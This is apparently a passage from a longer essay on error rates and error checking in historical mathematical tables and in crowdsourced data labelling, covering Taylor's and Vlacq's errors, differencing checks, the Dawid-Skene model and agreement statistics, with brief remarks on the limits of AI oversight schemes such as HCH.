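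We can roughly estimate an error rate for one page of the multiplication table that Charles Hutton computed for the Board. Someone recomputed the page and found about forty errors. The table gives 100,000 products, up to 100 × 1,000, and Hutton's *Tables of the products and powers of numbers* (1781) has 103 pages, some of which hold other material. A page of products therefore contains at least 970 on average, so the error rate on the recomputed page was at most about 4%. Lardner doesn't say how the page was chosen. A journal article, *On some errors in Dr. Hutton's tables of the products and powers* (1824), had drawn attention to the book ten years earlier, so people may have already known the page was bad.

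### Nineteen errors in Taylor's Logarithms

A comparison with an unpublished manuscript found nineteen errors in Michael Taylor's *Tables of logarithms of all numbers, from 1 to 101000* (1792), which also gives the logarithms of the sine and tangent for every second of arc in a right angle. The manuscript was by a Frenchman who was computing a similar table while Taylor prepared his, and who gave up publishing it when he heard of Taylor's. It eventually came to Charles Babbage, who designed machines to calculate and print tables. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed the corrections to Taylor's tables.

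A right angle has 324,000 seconds of arc, so Taylor's table has about 648,000 sines and tangents. If the comparison covered them all, one entry in 34,000 was wrong. Eighteen of the nineteen errors came from carrying, the step in addition where a 1 moves to the next column. Eleven were missing a carry, and seven had an extra one. The remaining error was a 9 printed upside down as a 6.

The nineteen wrong values came from about twelve separate slips. One forgotten carry spoiled six consecutive sines, and one unnecessary carry spoiled two. The tangent and cotangent of another angle are wrong by equal and opposite amounts, so the person computing them presumably derived one from the other.

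The corrections also contained errors. One was for the cosine of 14°18′3″, but the 1832 list gave the angle as 4°18′3″. The almanac for 1833 changed this to 14°18′2″, which is also wrong. Lardner proposed a third correction for the 1836 almanac and took this as proof that people could not keep errors out of such works.

The evidence seems to support a weaker claim. Christiano asked, about human judgement, whether a correcting step removes errors faster than it adds them. Here the first list corrected eighteen of the nineteen entries. The two misdirected corrections pointed to entries that did not contain the faulty digits, so a careful reader would have noticed a problem. The errors were also small. The worst, in that same cosine, would shift an angle by about 19 seconds of arc. That is a third of a nautical mile in a latitude, though in a lunar distance it could put a ship eight or nine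 miles out.

### Error rates

In 1827 Babbage published the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 108,000. He had no machine that could produce them, so he compiled them from older tables and had readers check the proofs repeatedly. The website History of Information reports that only nine errors were found in the first edition, or one per 12,000 logarithms. But *A reconstruction of Charles Babbage's table of logarithms (1827)* (Roegel, 2012) points to many wrong final digits above 100,000, where Babbage had copied the French table-maker Callet, who took little care over the last digit. Nine is therefore too low if every wrong digit counts as an error.

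Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, spent six years computing a table of natural logarithms to 48 decimal places, published in 1778. The Mathematical Tables Project later compared the first 20 places with its own values and found thirteen faulty entries. The table covers every whole number up to 2,200, the primes from there to 10,009, and some other numbers. It has at least 3,100 entries, so at most about one in 240 was faulty. Most of these errors, and perhaps all, were misprints.

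| Table | Errors found | Entries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutton's products (1781), one page | about 40 | at least 970 | at most 4% |
| Wolfram's natural logarithms (1778) | 13 | at least 3,100 | at most 0.4% |
| Babbage's logarithms (1827) | 9, not counting many last digits | 108,000 | at least 0.008% |
| Taylor's sines and tangents (1792) | 19 | about 648,000 | 0.003% |

The highest of these rates is more than a thousand times the lowest, a difference that would matter in a long chain of reasoning. If the leaves of a thousand-leaf AND tree failed independently at the rate of Taylor's entries, the tree would succeed 97% of the time. At the rate on Hutton's page, it would almost never succeed. However, these are error rates for finished books, after people had checked the figures and printers had set them. Human computers may have made errors at a much higher rate on their first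 attempts, which these counts don't measure.

### Whether use cleaned the tables

Lardner argued that for every error found in a table, many more must have escaped notice. In *Automatic Computation*, the historian Doron Swade gives two reasons for caution. First, Lardner was promoting Babbage's machine, and Babbage had supplied most of the technical material for the article. The article grew out of a lecture tour of northern English cities, where Lardner's hosts objected that the subject was too hard for a popular audience. He cut back the mathematics and presented the errors as a scandal, with great success. Second, Lardner appears to have ignored what Swade calls the "purification" of tables, as users found mistakes over decades and sometimes centuries.

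His figures were nevertheless still being repeated in 1873, when Marshall gave the count of 3,700 errors and the story of Taylor's errata to the Philosophical Society of Birmingham in *Babbage's Calculating Machine*. In Marshall's version, the third correction was needed the year after the second.

Given Swade's point about purification, a long errata list could mean that a table was carelessly made or that people had examined it thoroughly. Anyone who owned the book could copy the corrections into it, and some contemporaries trusted old tables for this reason. Thomas Keith, whose 1826 book on trigonometry Roegel quotes, wrote that the British logarithmic tables had "passed through so many hands" that people could depend on them, while new ones would require great caution. Publishers of Babbage's table, for example, reissued it until 1889 from the same stereotype plates, which are solid metal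 casts of the set type, and corrected errors in successive editions. Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, reports that people generally considered it the most accurate table of its day.

People were still finding errors in published tables in the twentieth century. H. Brandenburg's six-figure trigonometric table came out in Leipzig in 1932. A journal had already printed two sets of corrections to it when its column *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1947) reported two more errors. Correspondents in Palestine, one of them a superintendent of surveys, had sent in both.

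But using a table didn't reliably rid it of errors. Taylor's nineteen errors survived for about forty years, and it took a systematic comparison to find them. The table had 648,000 entries, so most users would never have looked up the wrong ones, and those who did might not have noticed a small error. The list of constants at the back of Babbage's book contained many errors, and most of them remained because his correctors concentrated on the main table.

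New editions could also make a table worse. In the preface to his *Mathematical tables*, Hutton complained that errors had multiplied intolerably in the fifth edition of Sherwin's tables, a standard work. Printers could make new mistakes on every page when they reset the type, a risk that stereotype plates largely removed. Corrections also did not always reach the next compiler. The mathematician Pitiscus recomputed 86 faulty pages of a famous trigonometric work in 1607, but the collection that published Wolfram's logarithms in 1778 still used the uncorrected pages.

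Swade is therefore right that Lardner's total is a poor guide to the accuracy of a well-used table. Correction seems to have worked best where many people used the same entries, the errors were large enough to notice, and the printer kept the plates.

### The record of the WPA tables

The Mathematical Tables Project has a much better reputation. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, states that few errors, if any, were ever found in the project's publications, and gives much of the credit to Blanch's meticulous organisation. NIST also praises the quality of the results, but adds that scientists were slow to respect the project because relief work carried a stigma. That makes the praise a little more credible, since the project's first readers had no particular reason to be generous.

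Neither agency gives an error count. NSA's listed sources are two articles on the project's history and an oral history interview, not an errata list. Users could report mistakes to the journal that corrected Brandenburg's table, which also reviewed the project's work, including a volume of physical tables in *Recent Mathematical Tables* (1943). Dividing the corrections in such a journal by the number of entries in each volume would test the project's reputation better than more praise would.

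The strongest numerical evidence comes from the project's table of natural logarithms, published in 1941. Staff compared about 80,000 of its values with A. J. Thompson's independent British table of base-10 logarithms to 20 places and, Roegel reports, found no error in either. The two tables were very unlikely to share an error by chance, so these 80,000 values were almost certainly right.

This one clean comparison doesn't show how accurate the project's other volumes were, or that the project was more accurate than Taylor, though it may well have been. At Taylor's error rate, a set of 80,000 entries would contain about 2.3 errors on average, and about one such set in ten would contain none. Clean sets would be even more likely if errors came in runs, as several of Taylor's did. The comparison also took place before publication, so it wouldn't have caught errors introduced in printing.

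All these counts exist because somebody could recompute the correct values, even if everyone who used the table believed the wrong ones. In 1834, recomputing a whole table took about as much labour as making it, and Lardner could report on only one page of Hutton. By 2012, Roegel could recompute all 108,000 of Babbage's logarithms with two different programs, which agreed on every one.

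## How human computing offices checked their work, and what the checks missed

The people who ran computing offices expected mistakes. Their most common precaution was duplicate computation, in which two or more people worked the same calculation separately and somebody compared the results. A disagreement showed that at least one result was wrong, but the comparison could miss an error because people sometimes made the same mistake.

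### Two computers and a comparer

*Eighteenth Century Computers*, an article by the historian Mary Croarken in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection*, describes how the *Nautical Almanac*'s tables were checked. Maskelyne gave each month of the almanac to two computers, who posted their tables to Greenwich. He passed both sets to a third person, the comparer, who looked for discrepancies and wrote to the computers with corrections. Discrepancies could easily arise because one entry could require a computer to look up twelve numbers in other tables and carry out fourteen arithmetical operations. In the worst case, one wrong digit could put a ship 60 miles off course.

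This only worked if the two computers worked separately. In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchins noticed that the tables from Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins were too similar to have been computed independently. Both men lived in London and went to the same coffee house, and they had been copying from each other. Maskelyne dismissed them and demanded payment for the extra work they had caused Hitchins. After that he tried to give each month to computers who lived far apart.

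Hitchins caught them because he knew roughly how often honest computers disagreed, and their tables agreed too often. A comparer who only looked for discrepancies would have accepted the tables.

Although Maskelyne could choose where his computers lived, he couldn't see who did the calculations. He hired a clergyman, John Edwards, in 1773, but according to Michael Romero of Colonial Williamsburg, Edwards's wife Mary did nearly all the work. She was very good at it and later computed for the almanac under her own name, so the substitution did no harm. However, the account books didn't reliably show whose calculations the comparer was checking.

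Even two computers who worked far apart could get the same wrong answer from a misprint, because every computer received the same books and followed the same written rules. To guard against this, the comparer worked out some typical values himself to look for systematic errors, and each year Maskelyne compared the almanac with its French counterpart, the *Connaissance des Temps*. Croarken reports that the almanac had an enviable reputation for accuracy, which she credits to Maskelyne's training and to the checks that computers made on their own work. She remarks that repeating a calculation is not the most effective way to find errors.

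### Agreement on a wrong number

Lardner considered separate computation the best check on arithmetic, but he reported that on many occasions three or more of Prony's computers had worked separately and returned the same wrong number. W. S. Stratford, who ran the *Nautical Almanac* in Lardner's day, had seen similar cases more than once.

Chance is a very poor explanation for this. Suppose each person gets 1% of entries wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly over 100 possible wrong values. Two people will agree on a wrong value about once in a million entries, and three people about once in ten billion. Prony's whole project needed only about 400,000 values. Lardner doesn't say how many occasions he meant by "many", and he was promoting a machine, but even two or three would be far more than independent mistakes would be likely to produce.

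He doesn't explain what went wrong either. A starting value may have been wrong. An error on one of the sheets prepared for Prony's computers would have given wrong results to everyone who worked from it, however carefully they added.

That can't explain Lardner's best-documented case, the star χ Cephei. Two people had separately calculated its right ascension (its east–west position in the sky) for the Astronomical Society's catalogue, and their results agreed in every figure. Stratford examined the catalogue and found nothing wrong. Francis Baily later noticed an inconsistency and recalculated the position, but got the same wrong number. He discovered by accident, when he went over his working again, that he had made the same mistake as the others.

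Three people made the same mistake, one of them while looking for errors, so a vote among them would have been unanimous for the wrong answer. Something in the calculation presumably made the mistake likely, though Lardner doesn't say what.

### Six errors from one Dutch table

Table makers also compared their work with older tables, assuming that several authors would not all have made the same mistakes. Babbage found how weak this assumption was while preparing his logarithms for the survey of Ireland. Six errors recurred in the tables he was using for comparison, and he traced them to a ten-figure table that Adriaan Vlacq had published in Gouda in 1628.

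According to Lardner, the same six errors were in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822, two published in Paris, and one each in Avignon, Berlin and Florence. Only the tables of Georg Vega and the more recent printings of Callet were free of them. The Royal Society also owned a table of logarithms in Chinese characters, with no source given. Babbage looked up the six numbers in it and found the same errors.

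Lardner slightly overstated the case. Babbage's comparison, which Roegel reprints, shows that Taylor's table and three editions of Hutton's had the right figures for two of the six numbers. The errors in those two numbers were in the seventh decimal place, where the user of a seven-figure table could see them. The other four errors were in the eighth place, which a seven-figure table leaves out, and they persisted through their effect on how compilers rounded the seventh digit.

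Two of the four errors began with loose type. The printer's inking balls had apparently pulled a 4 and an 8 out of neighbouring lines, and a pressman put each back in the other's place. One logarithm that should have ended in 35475 ended in 35875 instead. A compiler who dropped the last three figures should have kept 35, but the wrong digit made him round up to 36. Checking his shorter table against Vlacq would not have revealed the error, because Vlacq had the same wrong digit.

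The comparisons failed because the many tables came from very few calculations. Campbell-Kelly writes that for most of 300 years every published table of logarithms came, directly or indirectly, from the work of Vlacq and his English predecessor Henry Briggs. Computing a new table took so much labour that compilers edited and shortened existing ones instead. Agreement among twenty such tables therefore mainly showed that people had copied carefully.

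### Babbage's nine readings

Babbage understood well that checks could miss errors, but the early checks of his own logarithm table still missed some. He had printers reset Callet's logarithms in new type, then had readers compare the proofs with existing tables nine times. Before the printers cast the stereotype plates, the readers found 32 errors: ten in the logarithms, four in the columns of differences and eighteen in the figures marked with small dots to show that the last digit had been rounded up. Eight of the ten wrong logarithms were on the first sheet, before the printing house was used to the work. The readers found eight more errors after the plates were ready.

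One of the corrections was itself a mistake. The logarithm of 24626 ends in 3939, and the proofs had it right for the first three readings. A different set of readers then accidentally used tables that still had Vlacq's error, and changed the ending to 3940. The mistake went into the plates, and readers didn't catch it until the seventh and eighth readings. The same wrong ending appears in Roegel's reprint of the report on Babbage's discovery in the Astronomical Society's *Monthly Notices*, which listed what it called the correct logarithms for the six numbers.

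A seventh error of Vlacq's lasted much longer. Edward Sang, who had published a new table of logarithms, offered a free copy to anyone who found a mistake in it, and in 1872 a Dr Whitcom of Milwaukee wrote to him about the last figure of the logarithm of 52943. Sang traced the discrepancy to a misprint in Vlacq, 85868 for 85468, in *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms* (1872). The misprint had passed into Sherwin, Taylor, Callet, Hutton and the 1841 printing of Babbage, and gone unnoticed for 244 years.

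Babbage's preface lists which tables his readers used, so we can work out how the misprint survived nine readings. Two stopped before reaching it, at 20,000 and 47,500. Four more used Callet, Hutton and (twice) Taylor, which all had the misprint. Another used Gardiner's table, which also descended from Vlacq. That leaves two readings against Vega, so the readers had at most two chances of finding the error. Sang doesn't mention Vega, so either Vega's table had the misprint too or the readers overlooked the discrepancy both times.

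The checks were weaker above 100,000, because fewer tables went that high. Vega's ended there, Taylor's at 101,000 and Gardiner's at 102,100. For most of the last 8,000 numbers, the readers were comparing a copy of Callet's table with the original, or with Hutton's table, which had some of the same errors. In 1845 William Galbraith reported two large errors in this range that Callet, Babbage and Hutton shared, and complained that the others had copied Callet "without sufficient examination, though great pretensions are made by all to extreme care".

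Campbell-Kelly describes how the printer went bankrupt in the summer of 1826, while Babbage was planning a visit to Paris. Thomas Colby, the head of the Irish survey, had to skimp on the last of the proof-reading and did some of it in a tent on a mountain. A comparison of the last 8,000 logarithms with a German table of 1910, made for a twentieth-century index of tables, found two serious errors and 450 wrong final figures, or about one in every eighteen entries.

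### Differencing

A checker can test a table of a smoothly changing quantity without a second table or a second computer. The checker subtracts each entry from the next to get the first differences, subtracts those in the same way to get the second differences, and continues until the differences are constant or very small. An isolated error then stands out. For example, the cubes from 1 to 729 have third differences that are all 6 and fourth differences that are all zero. Suppose a copyist swaps two digits and writes 152 for 125.

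| | Correct table | Table with 152 in place of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512, 729 | 1, 8, 27, 64, 152, 216, 343, 512, 729 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169, 217 | 7, 19, 37, 88, 64, 127, 169, 217 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 48 | 12, 18, 51, −24, 63, 42, 48 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 33, −75, 87, −21, 6 |
| Fourth differences | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 27, −108, 162, −108, 27 |

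The fourth differences show where the error is and how big it is. A single wrong entry always produces the pattern 1, −4, 6, −4, 1, multiplied by the size of the error. Here the multiplier is 27 and the pattern is centred on the fifth cube, so the checker subtracts 27 from 152 and gets 125. The check works no matter how many people copied the wrong figure or how sure they were of it.

By the 1930s the *Nautical Almanac* had replaced duplicate computation with differencing. *Handling Figures* (1936), an article in New Zealand's Post, describes the office as L. J. Comrie had reorganised it around calculating machines. Staff produced an almanac of about two million figures without duplicating or repeating their calculations. The article calls repetition "the poorest possible check", because whoever repeats a calculation is liable to repeat the original fault. It gives the example of two navigators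 who each take a sight of the sun and look up its position in an almanac with a misprint. Both will get the wrong answer, and comparing their results won't expose the error, but differencing the almanac's column would reveal the misprint immediately.

Differencing by hand was slow, and the checker could make mistakes in the subtraction. Comrie's office used a commercial accounting machine that took differences up to the fifth and could check several hundred values an hour. The machine also printed the values, and staff pasted these onto the sheets for the printer, which avoided errors from copying by hand.

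Maskelyne's comparers had used differencing long before this. One computer calculated the moon's position for noon each day, and another, known as the anti-computer, calculated it for midnight. The comparer merged the two lists and took six rounds of differences. If one computer's values were all too large by the same amount, his own list would look smooth, but the merged list would zigzag. By the sixth differences, the zigzag would be 32 times the size of the original error. If both men had computed the noon positions, the comparer would have seen that they disagreed, but not which of them was wrong. He couldn't tell that from a regular zigzag in the merged list either, but an isolated slip would stand out at a particular noon or midnight, so he could trace it to one of them.

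Even the simplest form of the check would have found some of the errors in Taylor's *Logarithms*. A forgotten carry had made six consecutive sines too small by 10 in the last places. Each entry there should exceed the one before it by about 45, so subtracting neighbouring entries would have given 35 where the run of errors began and 55 where it ended.

Vlacq's misprint at 52943 would have been just as easy to find in his own book. With ten figures, the second differences near that number are only one or two units in the last place, and the misprint turns three of them into roughly 398, −802 and 398. The compilers who shortened his table to seven figures copied the misprint, but there it changes the last figure by just one unit. Rounding alone can move a second difference by two units, so the error is hard to tell from rounding in the shorter tables.

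### Errors that leave a table smooth

Differencing detects breaks in a pattern, so it can't detect an error that follows the pattern. If a computer adds 5 to every cube by mistake, every entry is wrong but the differences stay the same, so the table passes the check. The fourth differences are also still zero if he doubles every cube, or adds the square of each number to its cube.

The *Opus Palatinum*, the trigonometric work of 1596 that Pitiscus later corrected, contained a similar error. The last nine figures of the first cotangent were wrong. Because of how the table was computed, the error shrank slowly from one entry to the next and disappeared only on the eighty-sixth page. An error that fades so gradually may hardly disturb the differences between entries.

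The almanac was vulnerable to the same problem. If the lunar tables it was based on put the moon slightly too far ahead all year, every predicted position would be wrong, but two careful computers would still agree and the differences between successive positions would still be smooth. The error could be found only by observing the moon.

Differencing also needs entries that follow a regular pattern. Star catalogue entries do not, so one star's position cannot be used to check the next. This is one reason the mistake over χ Cephei was so hard to find. The catalogue's makers could have the calculation repeated, but they could not check the result against neighbouring values.

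### A second method

Lardner recommended that separate computers also use different methods. Sang's correction of Vlacq shows why. Sang already had the logarithms of smaller numbers to 28 places, and 52943 is 11 × 4813, so he added the logarithms of 11 and 4813 and got a result ending in 85468. This one calculation was clearly enough to correct more than two centuries of printed tables, because their figures had all been copied from the same source, which Sang had not used.

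At the Mathematical Tables Project, Gertrude Blanch's group did each calculation between three and ten times, using different methods. *David Grier, Lessons from the Ancient History of Crowd Sourcing* (2010), a listener's notes on a talk by the historian, describes her procedures. Blanch had to accept everyone the relief agency sent her, including people who couldn't concentrate and people who forgot to carry the ten, the kind of slip behind most of Taylor's errors. The notes attribute the reason for using different methods to Babbage: people "computing the same number the same way make the same mistakes".

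Few offices could have spared the labour for this, but a calculation that took ten times as much labour as necessary was hardly a drawback for a relief project. According to NSA, the project also had a separate group that checked the computers' sheets for errors.

The project's 1941 table of natural logarithms shows how some checks could catch errors that others missed. Staff started from Wolfram's 1778 table, which itself contained errors. They calculated the logarithm of a composite number by adding the logarithms of its factors. For a large prime, they averaged the logarithms of the even numbers on either side and added a small correction. For 10,037, those numbers are 10,036 = 4 × 13 × 193 and 10,038 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 239, and the correction is about five billionths.

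This method could spread an old mistake widely. Wolfram's logarithm of 829 was one of the faulty ones, and 829 has 120 multiples up to 100,000. Differencing would have exposed the error easily, because the logarithm of each multiple would have stood out from its neighbours. Staff differenced the values at 20 places, rounded them to 16 and differenced them again. Vlacq's successors had repeated his errors for two centuries, but this project ended up with a list of the mistakes it found in Wolfram's table, its starting point.

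Another check relied on a fixed difference between matching entries in different volumes. Two of the four volumes gave the logarithms of whole numbers, and the other two gave those of decimals up to 10. Since 3.5 is 35,000 divided by 10,000, its logarithm must be smaller than that of 35,000 by exactly the logarithm of 10,000, and the same holds for every other pair. Roegel reports that staff added up the entries in groups of ten and compared the sums, which must differ by 40 ln 10, or about 92.1034.

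This check would catch a slip in subtraction but not a wrong logarithm in the first two volumes, because the decimal volumes would inherit the error and the sums would still differ by the right amount. The comparison with Thompson's independent base-10 table could catch such an error. It would probably also have exposed a wrong value for ln 10, which a check that used the same wrong value would have missed. Staff made this comparison in groups of ten as well, so two equal and opposite errors in the same group could have cancelled out, though that was unlikely.

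A check of this kind takes little mathematical training to use, or even to invent. Mary Clem, who worked in the statistical laboratory at Iowa State, had only a high-school education but devised her own system of "zero checks", according to a Christian Science Monitor review of Grier's book on human computers. A zero check uses a quantity that must equal zero if the work is right. For example, if a clerk subtracts the average of a set of numbers from each of them, the results should add up to zero.

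Grier drew a lesson from this history for people who organise paid work online. The University of Washington's *Crowdsourcing* (2012), a set of lecture slides, credits a 2011 paper of his with the insight that switching to a different method can help even if the new method is worse. In the slides' example, workers read a sentence in which "Washington" means the state. In one version of the task, they choose a label for the word, such as "location" or "citytown". In the other, they choose between the Wikipedia articles on the state and the capital. A worker who is confused by one version may find the other clear.

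A less accurate method can be a better check than repeating a more accurate one. Suppose the usual method gets 20 questions in 1,000 wrong, and always the same 20. Repeating it will find none of these errors. Now suppose a cruder method gets 100 wrong, but its errors are unrelated to those 20. On average it will get about 18 of the 20 right, and each of those will show up as a disagreement between the two methods. It will also raise about 98 false alarms, so somebody will have to look at well over 100 questions to find the 18 errors.

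### More people or a known property

Some of these checks rely on more people, and others rely on a property that the right answer must have. A second computer, a comparer or a reader with an older table is useful only if they go wrong in different places from the first computer. Differencing and zero checks don't depend on this. The fourth differences of the cubes are zero whoever computed them, so the check can expose a mistake that everybody made. But somebody has to know the property, and an error that preserves it will pass. Using a second method combines the two approaches, because people still do the work but know in advance that two correct methods must give the same number.

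The oversight schemes mostly rely on asking more people. A majority vote among judges is duplicate computation. In HCH, the copies of a person are more likely to make the same mistakes than Maskelyne's computers were, because they share the same habits as well as the same books, and living far apart wouldn't change that. The person could tell different copies to approach a question in different ways, as Blanch did with her computers, but would have to think of those ways first.

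Some of the questions people want to put to these schemes have answers with properties that can be checked. Code can be run on inputs with known correct outputs, and a formal proof must pass the proof checker's kernel. Ordinary judgements tend to have weaker properties to check. For example, someone who thinks a bridge has a 70% chance of lasting a century should also think it has a 30% chance of not lasting. Checking this catches carelessness, but a person who is far too optimistic about every bridge can pass, just as a table of cubes passes a differencing check when every entry is too large by 5.

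The results of checking with a second method are also harder to interpret outside arithmetic. When Sang's sum disagreed with Vlacq's table, one of them had to be wrong. If two careful comparisons of transit designs favour different designs, one may contain a mistake, or they may have weighed cost and waiting time differently. The disagreement is still worth knowing about, but nobody can settle it by redoing the sums.

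## Error rates and error correction in crowdsourced labelling

Online labour platforms have revived the way Prony and Blanch divided work, with workers who never meet the person paying them. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the oldest, a requester splits a job into small tasks and offers a few cents for each. In a typical task, the worker sees a photograph, a web page or a sentence and chooses which of several categories it belongs to. AI developers have bought millions of these labels to train and test their systems.

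The main attraction of crowdsourced labelling is its low price. Ipeirotis, in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes a company that sorted websites for advertisers, from G for general audiences to X for pornography. An undergraduate intern could sort 200 sites an hour for $15. Workers on Mechanical Turk sorted 2,500 an hour for $12, or about half a cent per site, so ten of them could label every site for less than one intern would cost. The job needed that much checking because individual workers could be very unreliable, and one labelled 99% of the pornographic sites as suitable for everyone.

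### Three common controls

Requesters usually control errors through redundancy, having several workers label each item and taking the majority answer. This can still leave a fair number of errors. Several Mechanical Turk workers voted on each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in its validation set were wrong.

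Requesters also mix in questions with known answers and drop workers who miss too many. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) asked participants to label posts about well-being in bundles of 30, each including three posts that told them which label to choose. It excluded anyone who failed two of the three. If there were four labels, a worker who clicked at random would pass about one time in six. This kind of check catches inattention, but not attentive workers who misunderstand the task.

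Harder known-answer questions don't measure accuracy well either. Paritosh points out in *Human Computation Must Be Reproducible* that they are unrepresentative by design, since requesters often build them around mistakes they expect. The choice of questions can greatly change the error rate. When Ipeirotis's project paid people to find web pages that a trained classifier would get wrong, the classifier's error rate on the pages they tried was 10 to 100 times its rate on random pages. Those errors were a machine's, but Irving worried about the same gap between ordinary questions and the ones an adversary would choose.

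The third control is review by trusted workers, who may also disagree. For *SALUS* (2026), a method for auditing database benchmarks, two PhD students separately judged whether 298 database queries correctly answered their accompanying questions. They agreed on 257, or 86%. If every query was either right or wrong, the students made at least 41 mistakes in 596 judgements, or about 7%, not counting queries they both misjudged.

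### Find-Fix-Verify

Voting doesn't suit open-ended jobs such as editing, because two workers rarely write the same sentence. Soylent, an experimental add-in for Microsoft Word, sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk for shortening and proofreading. Its designers found that roughly 30% of workers' output on open-ended tasks was poor. One worker, given an error-filled paragraph about *Of Mice and Men*, corrected only the one word that a browser's spellchecker would have underlined. Others introduced new mistakes, such as calling the novel a film.

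Soylent split each job into three stages, a pattern called Find-Fix-Verify. To shorten a text, about ten workers each marked a passage that needed attention, and the system kept any that at least 20% of them marked. Three to five workers then rewrote each passage, and three to five new workers voted on the rewrites. Separating the first two stages stopped lazy workers from choosing the easiest thing to fix, and using new voters stopped workers from voting for their own rewrites.

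When Soylent shortened texts, verification reduced the share of ungrammatical edits only from 29% to about 20%. Of 126 suggested edits, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of these along with 15 good edits, which left 18 ungrammatical edits among the remaining 92. Workers did better at proofreading, where they caught 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29, even though 45% of their proposed corrections were ungrammatical. Word's grammar checker found only 15 errors, but the workers had missed seven of them, so it was useful as a second method.

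### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives careless workers as much weight as careful ones. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each worker is without knowing any of the right answers. In their model, each item has a true category that nobody observes. Each worker has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each answer for each true category. Someone who knew the true categories could fill in the tables by counting, and someone who knew the tables could work out the likely categories. The procedure alternates between the two:

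1. Guess each item's category, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each worker's table.
3. Use the tables to estimate each item's category again, which gives reliable workers more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to category j is proportional to

p(j) × e₁(j → l₁) × e₂(j → l₂) × …

Here p(j) is the share of items in category j, l₁ is the label that worker 1 gave, and e₁(j → l₁) is the probability that worker 1 gives that label when the true category is j.

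The model uses a table for each worker because a single error rate can mislead. Ipeirotis considers a collection in which 85% of the sites are G and 15% are X. A spammer who labels everything G is wrong 15% of the time. An honest worker who gets 80% of each kind right is wrong 20% of the time, so looks worse. The tables show the difference, because the spammer's answer is the same whatever the site contains.

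The chief executive of the company in Ipeirotis's example would have had an even higher error rate, 73% on a typical mix of sites. This person rated 80% of the G sites as PG (parental guidance) and every PG site as R (restricted). Because the bias was consistent, a PG from the chief executive always meant G, and only an R was ambiguous. The model can correct a systematic error like this when one worker makes it and the other workers' answers reveal it.

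### When most workers share a misconception

Suppose five workers sort 100 pictures of animals into fish and mammals. Half the pictures show fish and half show mammals, and 20 of the mammals are dolphins. Three workers think that dolphins are fish. Nobody makes any other mistake.

The majority vote labels the dolphins as fish, so the procedure starts with 70 fish and 30 mammals. Against those labels, the three mistaken workers appear to make no errors, while the two who label dolphins correctly appear to call 20 of the 70 fish mammals, an error rate of 29% on fish. The procedure then uses these error rates to re-estimate each dolphin's label. It rules out "mammal" because three workers called the dolphin a fish, and their estimated rate of calling mammals fish is zero. "Fish" remains possible because the other two workers are estimated to mislabel fish often. The dolphins therefore stay labelled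 as fish, and the estimates converge immediately.

| Workers | Actual error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three who think dolphins are fish | 20% | 0% |
| Two who know that dolphins are mammals | 0% | 20% |

A better starting guess wouldn't fully solve the problem. The procedure would stay at the correct labels if it started there, so it can settle on at least two solutions. The standard way to choose between them is to pick the one that makes the workers' answers more probable, but the wrong solution makes those answers about 100 billion times more probable than the correct one does.

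The conditional independence assumption fails here. It holds that once an item's true category is fixed, one worker's mistake carries no information about another's. In this case, whenever one worker calls a mammal a fish, two others do the same.

Known-answer questions would help if they included enough dolphins, but if they included none, all five workers would score 100%. Even if an expert labelled five of the 20 dolphins, the procedure would still label the other 15 as fish, because it starts from the majority vote on them. Ipeirotis recommends paying workers according to their estimated quality, which here would mean paying less to the two who were right.

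Anyone who looked at the disputed pictures would see the problem at once, because they all show dolphins. The model sees only the labels.

### Agreement and chance

Paritosh, who collected millions of human judgements at Google, argues that requesters should at least make sure their results are reproducible, meaning that different workers who follow the same instructions separately give the same answers. If workers agree no more often than they would by chance, their answers are no more useful than random ones. He was humbled by how often a task he thought he understood turned out not to be reproducible.

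The raw percentage of agreement is a poor test of this. In Paritosh's example, one airport bag in a thousand is unsafe, and two agents ignore the bags and say "safe" at random 99.9% of the time. They will both say "safe" for 99.8% of bags, and they will nearly always be right, but they will almost never find a dangerous bag. The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

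(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives the airport agents a score of 0 and perfect agreement a score of 1. The two students who checked database queries agreed 86% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement, so their score was 0.73. Paritosh cites a common guideline that treats scores between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions.

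Paritosh acknowledges that reproducible answers can still be wrong. He also insists that workers not consult each other. People in groups trade concessions and defer to prestigious members, so a group's answer is more like one observation than several. Christiano's reliability amplification lets its three assistants talk before they vote, which would sacrifice some independence in the hope of better proposals.

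### Recognising an answer that few people can produce

On some tasks most people give a wrong answer but can recognise the right one. In *How to Assure the Quality of Human Computation Tasks*, Sun, Dance and colleagues asked crowd workers to translate Chinese idioms. One idiom, about drawing a tiger, means attempting something beyond one's ability and failing. The correct translation was initially in the minority, and other answers included "painted tiger anti-dog" and "Who are you?".

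The researchers then ran a tournament. They drew two translations at random, asked one worker to pick the better one, and put the winner into a new pool. After 30 comparisons, the new pool replaced the old one. The correct translation was ahead after three rounds and made up about 90% of the pool after five, which took 150 comparisons in all.

The tournament works because a modest preference compounds over successive rounds. Workers preferred the correct translation 69% of the time over its closest rival, a literal version about a tiger that ends up looking like a dog. If those two were the only candidates and the correct one started with 30% of the pool, its share would rise to about 38% after one round and 74% after five. But if workers had preferred the literal version 69% of the time, the same process would have eliminated the correct translation. The tournament also depends on someone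 producing the correct translation. Sun and colleagues showed results for only one idiom, and a reader who wanted to know what the Chinese words literally mean might reasonably have preferred the literal version.

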